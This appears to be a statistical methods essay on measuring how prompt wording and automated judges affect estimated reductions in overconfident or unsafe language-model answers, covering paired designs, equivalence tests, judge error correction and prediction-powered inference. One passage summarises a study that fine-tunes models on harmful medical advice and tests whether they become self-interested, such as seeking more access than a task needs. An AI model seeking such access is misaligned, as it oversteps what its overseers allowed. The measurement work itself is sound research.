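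A model's confidence ratings can change even when its answers stay the same. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, took two models' answers to 99 trivia questions and asked each model how likely its answers were to be correct. They then repeated the request in a paraphrased form, and also asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from one. The counts in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

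| Model | New request | Average change in confidence | Answers that crossed 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Probability of being correct | 0.084 | 9 (9.1%) |
| DeepSeek Flash | Probability of being wrong | 0.043 | 4 (4.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Probability of being correct | 0.053 | 4 (4.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Probability of being wrong | 0.066 | 6 (6.1%) |

Few answers crossed the threshold. The Wilson interval is 5% to 16% for nine answers out of 99, and 2% to 10% for four. But overconfident errors were also rare, because DeepSeek gave only nine wrong answers in all and Sonnet gave eight. The paper doesn't report how many of the answers that crossed the threshold were wrong, so a new request could change the count of confident errors drastically or not at all.

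Meyer and colleagues attribute the crossings entirely to the prompt, which is a little too strong. They don't report a control that repeats the original request, and they couldn't set Sonnet's temperature to zero, so some of its ratings might have changed even with the same wording. The paper does give bootstrap intervals that include zero, but they concern whether averaging stated confidence with the agreement among repeated answers gives a better signal, not whether rewording had an effect.

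The timing of the confidence request also mattered. DeepSeek's calibration error was 0.029 when it stated its confidence along with the answer and 0.133 when a second call asked for it afterwards. A study that used one method at baseline and the other under the intervention could therefore report a large change in calibration that the intervention did not cause.

Karmakar and Chatterjee also compared two confidence requests, one for a decimal between 0 and 1 and one for a percentage. On MMLU-Pro, all five models in this comparison overstated their confidence under both. The average excess of confidence over accuracy hardly changed for Gemma-3-4B (78 and 77 points), Mistral-7B (71 and 70) or Qwen-2.5-7B (67 and 65). For Llama-3.2-3B it fell from 60 points to 32, but the 60 is an average over three prompts and the 32 comes from one, because the other two produced too few readable ratings. The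 fall may reflect the choice of prompts more than the change in request.

Unreadable ratings are especially likely to mislead when a study counts confident errors. On SST-2, Mistral gave a readable decimal in at least 94% of its replies under three of the four prompts, but in only 0.2% under the other. If a study treated unreadable ratings as low ones, switching to that prompt would appear to eliminate almost all of the model's confident errors. Researchers should report the share of readable ratings under each condition and wording.

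By contrast, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibration Is Not Enough* that models' stated confidence varied very little with the wording of the instruction. They tested 11 models and ten ways of measuring confidence, using ten wordings such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and compared each model's confidence across the wordings that led to equivalent answers. The average standard deviation of stated confidence was about 0.01 on one set of questions and 0.02 on another.

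This doesn't contradict the trivia study, because Xia and colleagues changed the instruction for answering and Meyer and colleagues changed the request for confidence. Some ratings can also cross the threshold despite a low average if many are close to it.

Confidence can also be steady without being good. Xia and colleagues found that for most methods, including stated confidence, scores barely changed when the meaning of a model's answer changed. They also simulated a method that bases confidence only on how hard each question is. Its scores were well calibrated and perfectly stable across answers, and their AUROC was 0.83, but they couldn't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

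### Reductions within each wording

All of these results describe single scores or ratings. A wording that makes errors more common under both conditions may leave the difference between the two unchanged. Guo and colleagues saw something similar in their study of misleading heart-rhythm labels. A new wording made the model less trusting, but the advantage of the better reliability score remained.

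A researcher has to calculate the reduction separately for each wording to find out whether wording affects it. The following table shows these reductions for two invented instructions, X and Y, each tested on 100 questions in four styles. The figures are percentages of answers that are overconfident errors, and reductions are in percentage points.

| Style of question | X: baseline | X: intervention | X: reduction | Y: baseline | Y: intervention | Y: reduction |
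|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 60 | 40 | 20 | 46 | 10 | 36 |
| Plain | 50 | 31 | 19 | 44 | 18 | 26 |
| Chatty | 40 | 19 | 21 | 45 | 31 | 14 |
| Terse | 30 | 10 | 20 | 45 | 41 | 4 |
| **Average** | 45 | 25 | 20 | 45 | 25 | 20 |

Both instructions reduce errors by 20 points on average. With X, the style of the question changes the baseline rate by up to 30 points but the reduction by only 2. With Y, the baseline is almost constant, but the reduction ranges from 4 to 36 points. Wording therefore affects the reduction much more with Y than with X, although baseline rates alone would suggest the opposite.

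Comparing across styles would be even worse. Comparing X's formal baseline with its terse intervention gives a reduction of 50 points, while comparing its terse baseline with its formal intervention gives an increase of 10 points.

X's reduction is stable in percentage points, but as a share of the baseline it rises from 33% for formal questions to 67% for terse ones. Researchers should therefore decide beforehand whether they are claiming stability in percentage points or relative to the baseline, as they should when comparing models.

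### Crossing questions, wordings and conditions

The table requires a crossed design, in which the model answers every question in every wording under both conditions. With 100 questions and four wordings, this takes 800 answers. Let D be the paired difference for question i in wording w. Averaging D over the questions gives the reduction for one wording. To compare two wordings, the researcher subtracts again within each question:

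$$G_i = D_{i,\text{formal}} - D_{i,\text{terse}}$$

The average of G is the gap between the two reductions. If the standard deviation of G is 0.75, the gap has a standard error of 7.5 points with 100 questions. The 32-point gap between Y's formal and terse reductions is then more than four standard errors from zero. A 2-point gap, like the largest one for X, would be far from significant.

Questions stay paired across wordings, as they do across conditions, because an instruction affects the model's answers to some questions however the user phrases them and never affects its answers to others. Subtracting within each question removes that variation.

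Karmakar and Chatterjee lose the advantage of pairing when they compare their two confidence requests. They resample the decimal ratings and the percentage ratings independently, on the grounds that the replies differ. But pairing requires only that the questions be the same, and both requests used the same 500 questions. If the results under the two requests had a correlation of 0.5, independent resampling would make the interval for their difference about 40% too wide.

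Missing ratings are a better reason to hesitate, since a question may have a readable rating under one request but not the other. The bootstrap can handle this by drawing question identifiers and using whatever readable ratings each one has. The choice probably did little harm in the audit, because the audit's main conclusion is that the models were overconfident under both requests. It would matter more in a study meant to show that the two requests gave the same result.

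Wordings can be compared in this way only if they have something in common across questions, such as a style or a fixed template. The third paraphrase of one question usually has nothing in common with the third paraphrase of another. When the paraphrases are unrelated like this, it makes more sense to average the paired differences over each question's paraphrases and calculate the standard error from those averages.

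The design also differs when researchers reword the instruction against overconfidence. An ordinary baseline doesn't contain that instruction, so one baseline run can serve for every version. The difference between two reductions is then the difference between the rates of overconfident errors under the two wordings. But an unusually high baseline would raise all the reductions together, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation of the effect's size.

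### Average and worst wording

The average reduction across wordings estimates the reduction users would see if they wrote in each style equally often. If a developer knows that most users write tersely, terse questions should have more weight. With Y, giving terse questions 70% of the weight and the other styles 10% each lowers the average reduction from 20 points to about 10.

The four styles may also be treated as a sample from a wider range of styles. As with a sample of models, the interval then has to include the variation between styles, which more questions can't reduce. Y's four reductions have a standard deviation of 14 points, so even with unlimited questions, the 95% interval for the average over all such styles would run from about −2 to 42 points.

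The result for the worst wording is more relevant than the average when a failure would be dangerous and nobody controls how users write. A hospital might reject Y because it barely reduces overconfident errors on terse questions, even though its average reduction is good. *Brittlebench* similarly reports the largest fall within each kind of change.

The lowest of several estimates is usually too low. Suppose four wordings have the same true reduction, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 4 points. The lowest estimate will on average be about 4 points below the truth, and with ten wordings it will be about 6 points below. Trying more wordings therefore tends to produce a lower minimum even if wording has no effect. Using the same questions for each wording makes this bias smaller, because the estimates then share some of their error. Testing the apparently worst wording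 again on new questions gives an unbiased estimate of its reduction.

A developer can choose one version of the instruction and keep it, so the worst version doesn't matter much after deployment. But the version with the largest reduction probably benefited from luck, so its result probably overstates the reduction. That version also needs a test on new questions before anyone quotes its result.

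### Why "not significantly different" does not mean "the same"

Afrasyab's two rewordings of the evidence-sufficiency prompt worked about as well as the original. In 160 pairs per wording, each of the three wordings reduced the number of flagged answers by a net 45 or 47. A new calculation, which treats the pairs as independent, gives each reduction a confidence interval of roughly 8 points on either side if between a third and two fifths of the pairs were discordant.

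The similarity is encouraging, but the lack of a significant difference wouldn't prove that the wordings work equally well. A test with few questions rarely finds a significant difference, even when one wording works better.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin m, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The test then has to rule out both a difference below −m and a difference above +m. If d is the estimated difference and SE its standard error, both of these must hold:

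$$\frac{d+m}{\text{SE}} > 1.645 \qquad \frac{m-d}{\text{SE}} > 1.645$$

This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between −m and +m. A 90% interval, instead of the usual 95%, is enough to keep the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence to at most 5%, because the true difference can't be both below −m and above +m.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applies this reasoning to changes in models' behaviour. He fine-tuned (further trained) two small models on medical advice that was partly or wholly harmful, then checked whether they had become more self-interested, for example by seeking more access than a task needed. The test had 30 questions in six paraphrases each, and every model answered each paraphrase twice. Kaplan paired the answers by paraphrase and resampled whole questions. In one comparison,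 the correlation among paraphrases tripled the variance, so 360 paired replies gave about as much information as 120 independent ones.

These three comparisons all failed to find a significant change. A negative figure means that the share of acceptable answers fell.

| Comparison | Change in points | 90% interval | Within ±5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning on: 75% harmful advice against all correct | −1.2 | −2.9 to 0.9 | yes |
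| Qwen with reasoning off: 25% harmful advice against all correct | −4.7 | −9.2 to 0.3 | no |
| Llama: all correct advice against no fine-tuning | −2.2 | −8.6 to 4.2 | no |

The width of Qwen's interval in the top row implies a standard error of about 1.2 points. With a margin of 5, the two ratios are (−1.2 + 5)/1.2 = 3.2 and (5 + 1.2)/1.2 = 5.2, and both exceed 1.645. For Llama the standard error is about 3.9, so the smaller ratio is 0.7. Llama's behaviour may not have changed, or it may have worsened by 8 points.

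Even the result for Qwen is less certain than it looks, because Kaplan ran the models in that comparison on different server instances. He found that measurements of the unmodified model could differ by up to about 3 points between instances. The interval doesn't account for this variation, and a 3-point shift in the unfavorable direction would move its lower end to −5.9.

Kaplan also says he hadn't fixed the margin before measuring, although he had treated 5 points as "no effect" when planning the measurements. Choosing the margin afterwards has the same weakness as choosing the limit on lost answers afterwards. Kaplan partly makes up for this by reporting the smallest margin each result would pass, so readers can apply their own.

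His earlier paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), did set the margin first. He tested whether cheaper ways of running a model made its answers worse on a seven-point scale, with 0.3 points as the smallest difference that would matter in practice. With 220 prompts, a version that stored the model's weights at 4-bit instead of 16-bit precision passed, while 3-bit versions did not.

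The same test applies to the clinical rewordings, whose reductions differ by at most 1.25 points. The published results don't include how many answers changed label between two versions of the prompt. If 20% did, the largest difference would have a standard error of about 3.5 points and a 90% interval of about −5 to 7, so the rewordings would pass with a margin of 10 points and fail with a margin of 5.

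For a test that has an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when the two wordings really are equally effective, the number of pairs is approximately

$$N \approx \frac{8.6 \times \text{variance of the pair-level difference}}{m^2}$$

If 20% of labels change, the variance is about 0.2. A margin of 10 points then requires about 170 pairs, close to the 160 in the clinical study, and a margin of 5 points requires nearly 700. Checking only whether a new wording is worse takes one of the two tests and fewer pairs.

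An equivalence result applies only to the settings tested. When Kaplan switched off reasoning in the Qwen model that had passed the equivalence test with a margin of 5 points, its share of acceptable answers was 30 points lower than that of the model trained on correct advice. He used the same questions and weights as before.

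## Whether an automated judge can measure the reduction

Automated judges make mistakes, as the clinical study showed. These mistakes may matter less in a paired comparison, because the same judge labels both conditions. Kaplan argues that a judge's blind spots and biases cancel if they are the same before and after a change to the model, except when the change falls entirely within the blind spots.

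### When the mistakes cancel

Let p be the true rate of unsafe answers in one condition, Se the judge's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The judge flags a share Se of the unsafe answers and, by mistake, a share 1 − Sp of the safe ones. The flagged rate r is therefore

$$r = \text{Se}\,p + (1-\text{Sp})(1-p) = (1-\text{Sp}) + J\,p, \qquad J = \text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1$$

Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth. If sensitivity and specificity are the same at baseline (A) and under the intervention (B), the first term cancels:

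$$r_A - r_B = J\,(p_A - p_B)$$

If J is positive, the measured reduction is smaller than the true one but has the same sign. Suppose an intervention lowers the true rate from 30% to 10%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The judge flags 41% of answers at baseline and 27% under the intervention, a reduction of 14 points instead of 20. The judge's errors therefore only partly cancel in the comparison.

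The relative reduction is distorted more. Its true value is 67%, but the judge's labels give 34% because false alarms inflate the baseline. Afrasyab advises reporting judged safety effects as "directional and relative" instead of as absolute rates. If "relative" means a percentage of the baseline, equal error rates preserve only the direction of the effect.

### A flagged rate that should be impossible

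Equal error rates have a consequence that researchers can check. A judge that flags unsafe answers at least as often as safe ones will flag at least 1 − Sp of the answers in every condition, even if none is unsafe. In the clinical study's third review set, the judge had a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.55. With those error rates, no condition could have a flagged rate below 45%, yet the judge flagged only 24.7% of answers under the evidence-sufficiency prompt. The upper confidence limit for specificity, 0.67, still implies at least 33%. (All the calculations in this part are new and use Afrasyab's published figures.)

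Either the judge's error rates differed between the prompts, or the reviewed answers don't represent the main test, or both. The review set included answers from the prompt that told models to commit, which wasn't part of the main comparison. The flagged rate for the two main prompts combined was 37.0%, also below 45%. Sampling error in the specificity estimate could explain the 37.0%, but not the 24.7%.

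An unrepresentative sample is less convincing as the whole explanation given the results from the first review set, which Afrasyab balanced across models and conditions. Its published percentages correspond to about 45 false alarms among 112 safe answers, a specificity of about 60% (interval 51% to 68%). Even at the upper end of that interval, the flagged rate still shouldn't fall below 32%. In the third set, only two of the roughly 27 false alarms came from answers to the evidence-sufficiency prompt. This would be strong evidence of unequal error rates if those answers made up a third of the set, but weak evidence if there were only a few of them.

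A drop in false alarms could account for most of the 24.7-point reduction. If the specificity at baseline was 0.55, the flagged rate of 49.3% corresponds to a true rate of 7.9%. The true reduction could then be at most 7.9 points, and the other 17 or so would come from fewer false alarms. If the specificity was 0.67, the true baseline rate would be 24%, and nearly the whole reduction could be real. The doctors labelled too few answers to determine which specificity is closer to the truth.

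### A reduction made of false alarms

In the next example the intervention has no effect on safety. Each condition has 1,000 answers, of which 100 are unsafe.

| | Baseline | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers the judge flags (of 100) | 90 | 90 |
| Safe answers the judge flags (of 900) | 360 | 180 |
| **All flagged answers** | 450 | 270 |

The judge's labels show a reduction of 18 points. If the same 100 questions produce the unsafe answers both times and the judge's mistakes are otherwise independent, the 95% interval is about 14 to 22 points.

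The judge's error rates can differ between the two prompts even if it applies the same standard to both. Suppose it flags 60% of safe answers that look borderline, such as a correct recommendation with no explanation, and 20% of those that are clearly safe. If half the safe answers at baseline are borderline, the judge flags 40% of all safe answers. If the intervention adds an explanation to every safe answer, making them all clearly safe, the judge flags 20%. Its specificity rises from 0.6 to 0.8 because the answers have changed. The clearer answers may be an improvement, but they are not a reduction in unsafe advice. Any intervention that changes how answers read can have this effect, so equal error rates are a strong assumption even with an unchanged judge.

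In general, the measured reduction has three parts:

$$r_A - r_B = J_A(p_A-p_B) + (\text{Sp}_B-\text{Sp}_A)(1-p_B) + (\text{Se}_A-\text{Se}_B)\,p_B$$

When few answers are unsafe, 1 − p is close to 1, so the measured reduction includes almost all of the change in the false-alarm rate. A change in sensitivity affects it much less.

Unequal error rates can also reverse a result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. The answer key showed that Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's labels put it 12.7 points behind. The judge had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct solutions but only 75% of Gemma's. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy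 Research* (2026) also warns that errors in model-made labels can weaken, exaggerate or reverse a relationship.

### What control prompts and more judges can exclude

A control prompt can rule out one feature of the answers as the cause of a reduction. In the clinical study, the section labels can't explain the 14.8 points that the instruction to abstain added. Afrasyab acknowledges that bias could still distort his results if it varies with the prompt, and a judge that rewards a cautious tone would have this kind of bias.

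A more direct test would edit finished answers and run the judge on them again. Researchers could add section labels to baseline answers, or a stock phrase about uncertainty to unsupported ones, changing nothing else. Any change in the flagged rate would come from the judge, because the advice is the same. Kaplan's null test can't detect a judge that responds to style, because it compares two samples from an unchanged model, and both have the same style.

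A second judge can expose mistakes specific to the first. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the measured reduction in the clinical study was 13.1 points. Its specificity in the third review set was 98%, but that estimate comes from only 43 safe answers, and the lower end of its interval is 88%. The judge could therefore be wrongly flagging up to 12% of safe answers at baseline, and a drop in these false alarms could account for most of the 13.1 points. Both judges may also be biased toward cautious wording, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence of a real reduction.

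Messing also tested the usual intervals on 4,676 contests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. With one judge and one wording, the usual 95% interval contained the target only 78% of the time at a sample size of 2,000. At a sample size of 100, the interval was wider and its coverage was reasonable. In his safety and political-ideology tests, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that included variation across judges and wordings.

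The target in the Chatbot Arena simulation was the average over three judges and five wordings, so the 78% measures how much the judges disagreed, not whether any of them was right. Averaging raised agreement with the human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when judges rated answers on a five-point scale, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they picked a winner directly.

For the safety test, Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings would halve the standard error at nine times the cost. Adding two more wordings and repeating every call eight times would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the standard error by only another 5%.

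His framework doesn't yet include interactions between the judge and the system under test, which are the errors that don't cancel in a paired comparison. Computing the reduction separately with several judges would show how much they disagree, but two judges are far too few to estimate the spread. Treating the clinical study's two reductions as a random sample of judges gives an average of 18.9 points with a half-width of about 74 points. Even using many judges would show only whether they agree with each other. As Messing notes, checking whether they are correct requires outside evidence such as human labels.

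### Human labels from both conditions

In the simplest design, researchers draw questions at random and people label both answers to each, in random order and without knowing which prompt produced them. However, the evidence-sufficiency prompt produces headings such as "EVIDENCE MISSING", so a doctor could easily guess which prompt produced an answer. Putting all the answers into one format before the review would help hide the prompt, if it leaves their content intact.

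The sample of answers that people review shouldn't depend on the judge's labels unless the analysis corrects for it. Suppose people review half of the flagged answers and a tenth of the passed ones, and find 40 unsafe answers in the first group and 2 in the second. The judge seems to have caught 40 of 42 unsafe answers, or 95%. But each reviewed answer represents two answers if it was flagged and ten if it passed, so the judge's estimated sensitivity is 80 out of 100, or 80%.

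People also disagree about which answers are unsafe. In the clinical study's third set, two doctors agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.92), while the third agreed with them much less (0.51 to 0.57). Counting an answer as unsafe if any doctor said so changes the judge's sensitivity from 6 out of 6 to 7 out of 8.

### Correcting the flagged rates

Researchers can use the human labels to estimate the judge's error rates and then solve the first equation for the true rate:

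$$\hat p = \frac{r + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges. (They and Fiedler count correct answers instead of errors, which swaps sensitivity and specificity but leaves J the same.)

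With the third review set's error rates, the formula gives the clinical study a true rate of 7.9% at baseline and −37% under the intervention. The corrected reduction would be 44.8 points, far more than the baseline rate allows. A negative rate indicates that the error rates don't fit the data. Lee and colleagues' confidence interval replaces values below 0 with 0, which is sensible when they are only slightly negative but would hide a result like this one. Researchers should therefore also report the limits before this replacement.

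Using the same error rates for both conditions can make a bias worse. In the example with no true effect, correcting both conditions with the intervention's error rates increases the false reduction from 18 points to 26. The same happened with real data in Fiedler's biology comparison. Correcting both models with the error rates from Qwen's answers moved the estimate from −12.7 to −33.0 points, with an interval of −49.3 to −19.4, although the true difference was +4.8.

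In his mathematics comparison, the judge's J didn't differ significantly between the models. The true difference was only +0.3 points, but the shared correction gave −8.9, with an interval that excluded zero. Failing to find a difference in the judge's error rates is therefore not enough to justify using the same rates for both models.

The interval has to include the uncertainty of the human sample. If people label h₁ unsafe and h₀ safe answers, and the judge labels N answers in one condition, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

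$$\text{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{N} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{h_0} + p^2\,\frac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{h_1}\right]$$

Having the judge label more answers shrinks only the first term. If the true rate is 10%, a one-point error in the specificity changes the corrected rate nine times as much as a one-point error in the sensitivity. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labeling a small pilot sample first, then labeling more of whichever kind of answer contributes more uncertainty.

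For a paired reduction with shared error rates, Fiedler gives

$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{J}\right) \approx \frac{V}{N J^2} + \frac{(r_A-r_B)^2}{J^4}\left[\frac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{h_0}+\frac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{h_1}\right]$$

where V is the variance of the judge's paired differences. Both formulas fail when the sample contains no mistakes. A sensitivity of 6 out of 6 makes Se(1 − Se) zero, as if six answers had settled the matter. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which turns 6 out of 6 into 7 out of 8.

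### Combining many judge labels with few human ones

If people have labelled both answers to a random sample of questions, the average of their paired differences already estimates the true reduction. The judge is useful only if it makes that estimate more precise. Prediction-powered inference is a family of methods for doing this. Applied to paired differences, the version called PPI++ gives

$$\text{reduction} = \bar D_{\text{human}} + \lambda\,\bigl(\bar M_{\text{judge only}} - \bar M_{\text{human}}\bigr)$$

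The first term is the average paired difference in the human labels. The other two are average paired differences in the judge's labels, one on the questions that only the judge labelled and one on the questions that people also labelled. If the judge's labels show an unusually small reduction on the questions that people labelled, the bracket is positive and raises the estimate. The judge's bias appears in both averages and cancels, even if its error rates differ between the prompts. This requires both sets of questions to be random samples from the same population.

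The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's differences follow the human ones. With n questions in the human sample and N in the judge-only sample, the best value is

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(D,M)}{\text{Var}(M)\,(1+n/N)}$$

The following table compares the methods on the earlier example, in which the true rate falls from 30% to 10% and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 under both prompts. The judge alone labels 1,000 questions, and people label both answers to another 200. The true share of discordant pairs is 24%, and the judge's mistakes are independent. The figures are each method's expected result in percentage points, calculated for this report.

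| Method | Reduction and half-width | Needs equal error rates? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge labels, uncorrected | 14 ± 3.9 | yes, and still shrinks the reduction |
| Human labels alone | 20 ± 6.2 | no |
| Correction with shared error rates | 20 ± 6.0 | yes |
| Correction with separate error rates | 20 ± 12.0 | no |
| Combined estimate, λ = 1 | 20 ± 8.6 | no |
| Combined estimate, best λ (0.30) | 20 ± 5.5 | no |

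The uncorrected judge's interval is the narrowest, but it excludes the true reduction. Correcting each condition separately gives an interval almost twice as wide as the one from the human labels alone, because the method uses those labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, not to measure the reduction directly. Treating the estimated error rates as exact would shrink the half-widths of both corrected intervals to 5.5 points, which is far too narrow for the separate correction.

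The combined estimate is the best of these, but the gain is small. The correlation between human and judge differences here is about 0.5, so even unlimited judge labels would help only about as much as a third more human labels.

Fiedler disagrees with Lee and colleagues, who prefer the 1978 correction to prediction-powered inference because it remains valid when the human-labelled answers and the test answers have different true error rates, whereas prediction-powered inference becomes biased. The correction still requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same, and Fiedler's results show that it can fail badly when they change.

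For a comparison of two prompts, researchers can usually draw the human sample from the test itself, which removes the problem Lee and colleagues raise. That favours the combined estimate, but it can still be wrong. In the biology comparison, PPI++ got the direction right but estimated a difference of +14.9 points, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 excluded the true value of 4.8. Its interval also missed the true value with the second judge, when people labelled the full calibration set. Both judges used the same calibration questions, so one unlucky sample could explain both misses.

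### When a few human labels are better

Even with equal error rates, a corrected judge can give a less precise estimate than the human labels used to correct it would give alone. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge improves precision, for a single rate and assuming unlimited judge labels. Their condition implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both when half the answers are errors, and about 93% when a tenth are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another test of chatbot answers.

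Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, study a related decision, whether a system's failure rate is below a set tolerance α. (This is Chen Feng, not the Feng whose team released the Real-POCQi questions.) A team might ask this after a successful intervention, because a large reduction can still leave too many errors. Their test converts the tolerance into the flagged rate it implies, α′ = (1 − Sp) + Jα, and then subtracts a margin for uncertainty. With a 5% risk of wrongly certifying an unsafe system, the flagged rate must be below

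$$\alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{N}+\alpha^2\,\frac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{h_1}+(1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{h_0}}$$

Suppose the tolerance is 25%, the judge labels 10,000 answers, and people label 100, of which 25 are unsafe. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the converted tolerance is 37.5%, and the judge must flag fewer than 31.2% of answers for the system to be certified, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 16%. If researchers knew the judge's error rates exactly, a true rate of about 24% would be low enough. Feng and colleagues call this loss from estimating the error rates the "oracle gap". With only the 100 human labels, researchers could certify a system with an observed failure rate below about 18%, so in this example the 10,000 judge labels make certification harder.

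In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the test had much more power than one using human labels alone when the judge was good, but prediction-powered inference usually had more still. They accept the loss of power because their method shows how the judge errs, which helps in choosing a judge. They describe the 5% limit as a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem includes an extra error that disappears only as the samples grow. They also warn that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare or the human sample is very small. A sample with six unsafe answers, like the clinical study's, is close to those conditions.

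Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals, along with the difference in J between the systems compared. A test of two prompts therefore needs a separate table of counts for each prompt, comparing the judge's labels with the human labels. Afrasyab's files include the doctors' rating sheets and the answer keys, so it should be possible to make these tables for the 120 answers in his first review set and see whether false alarms were less common under the evidence-sufficiency prompt.
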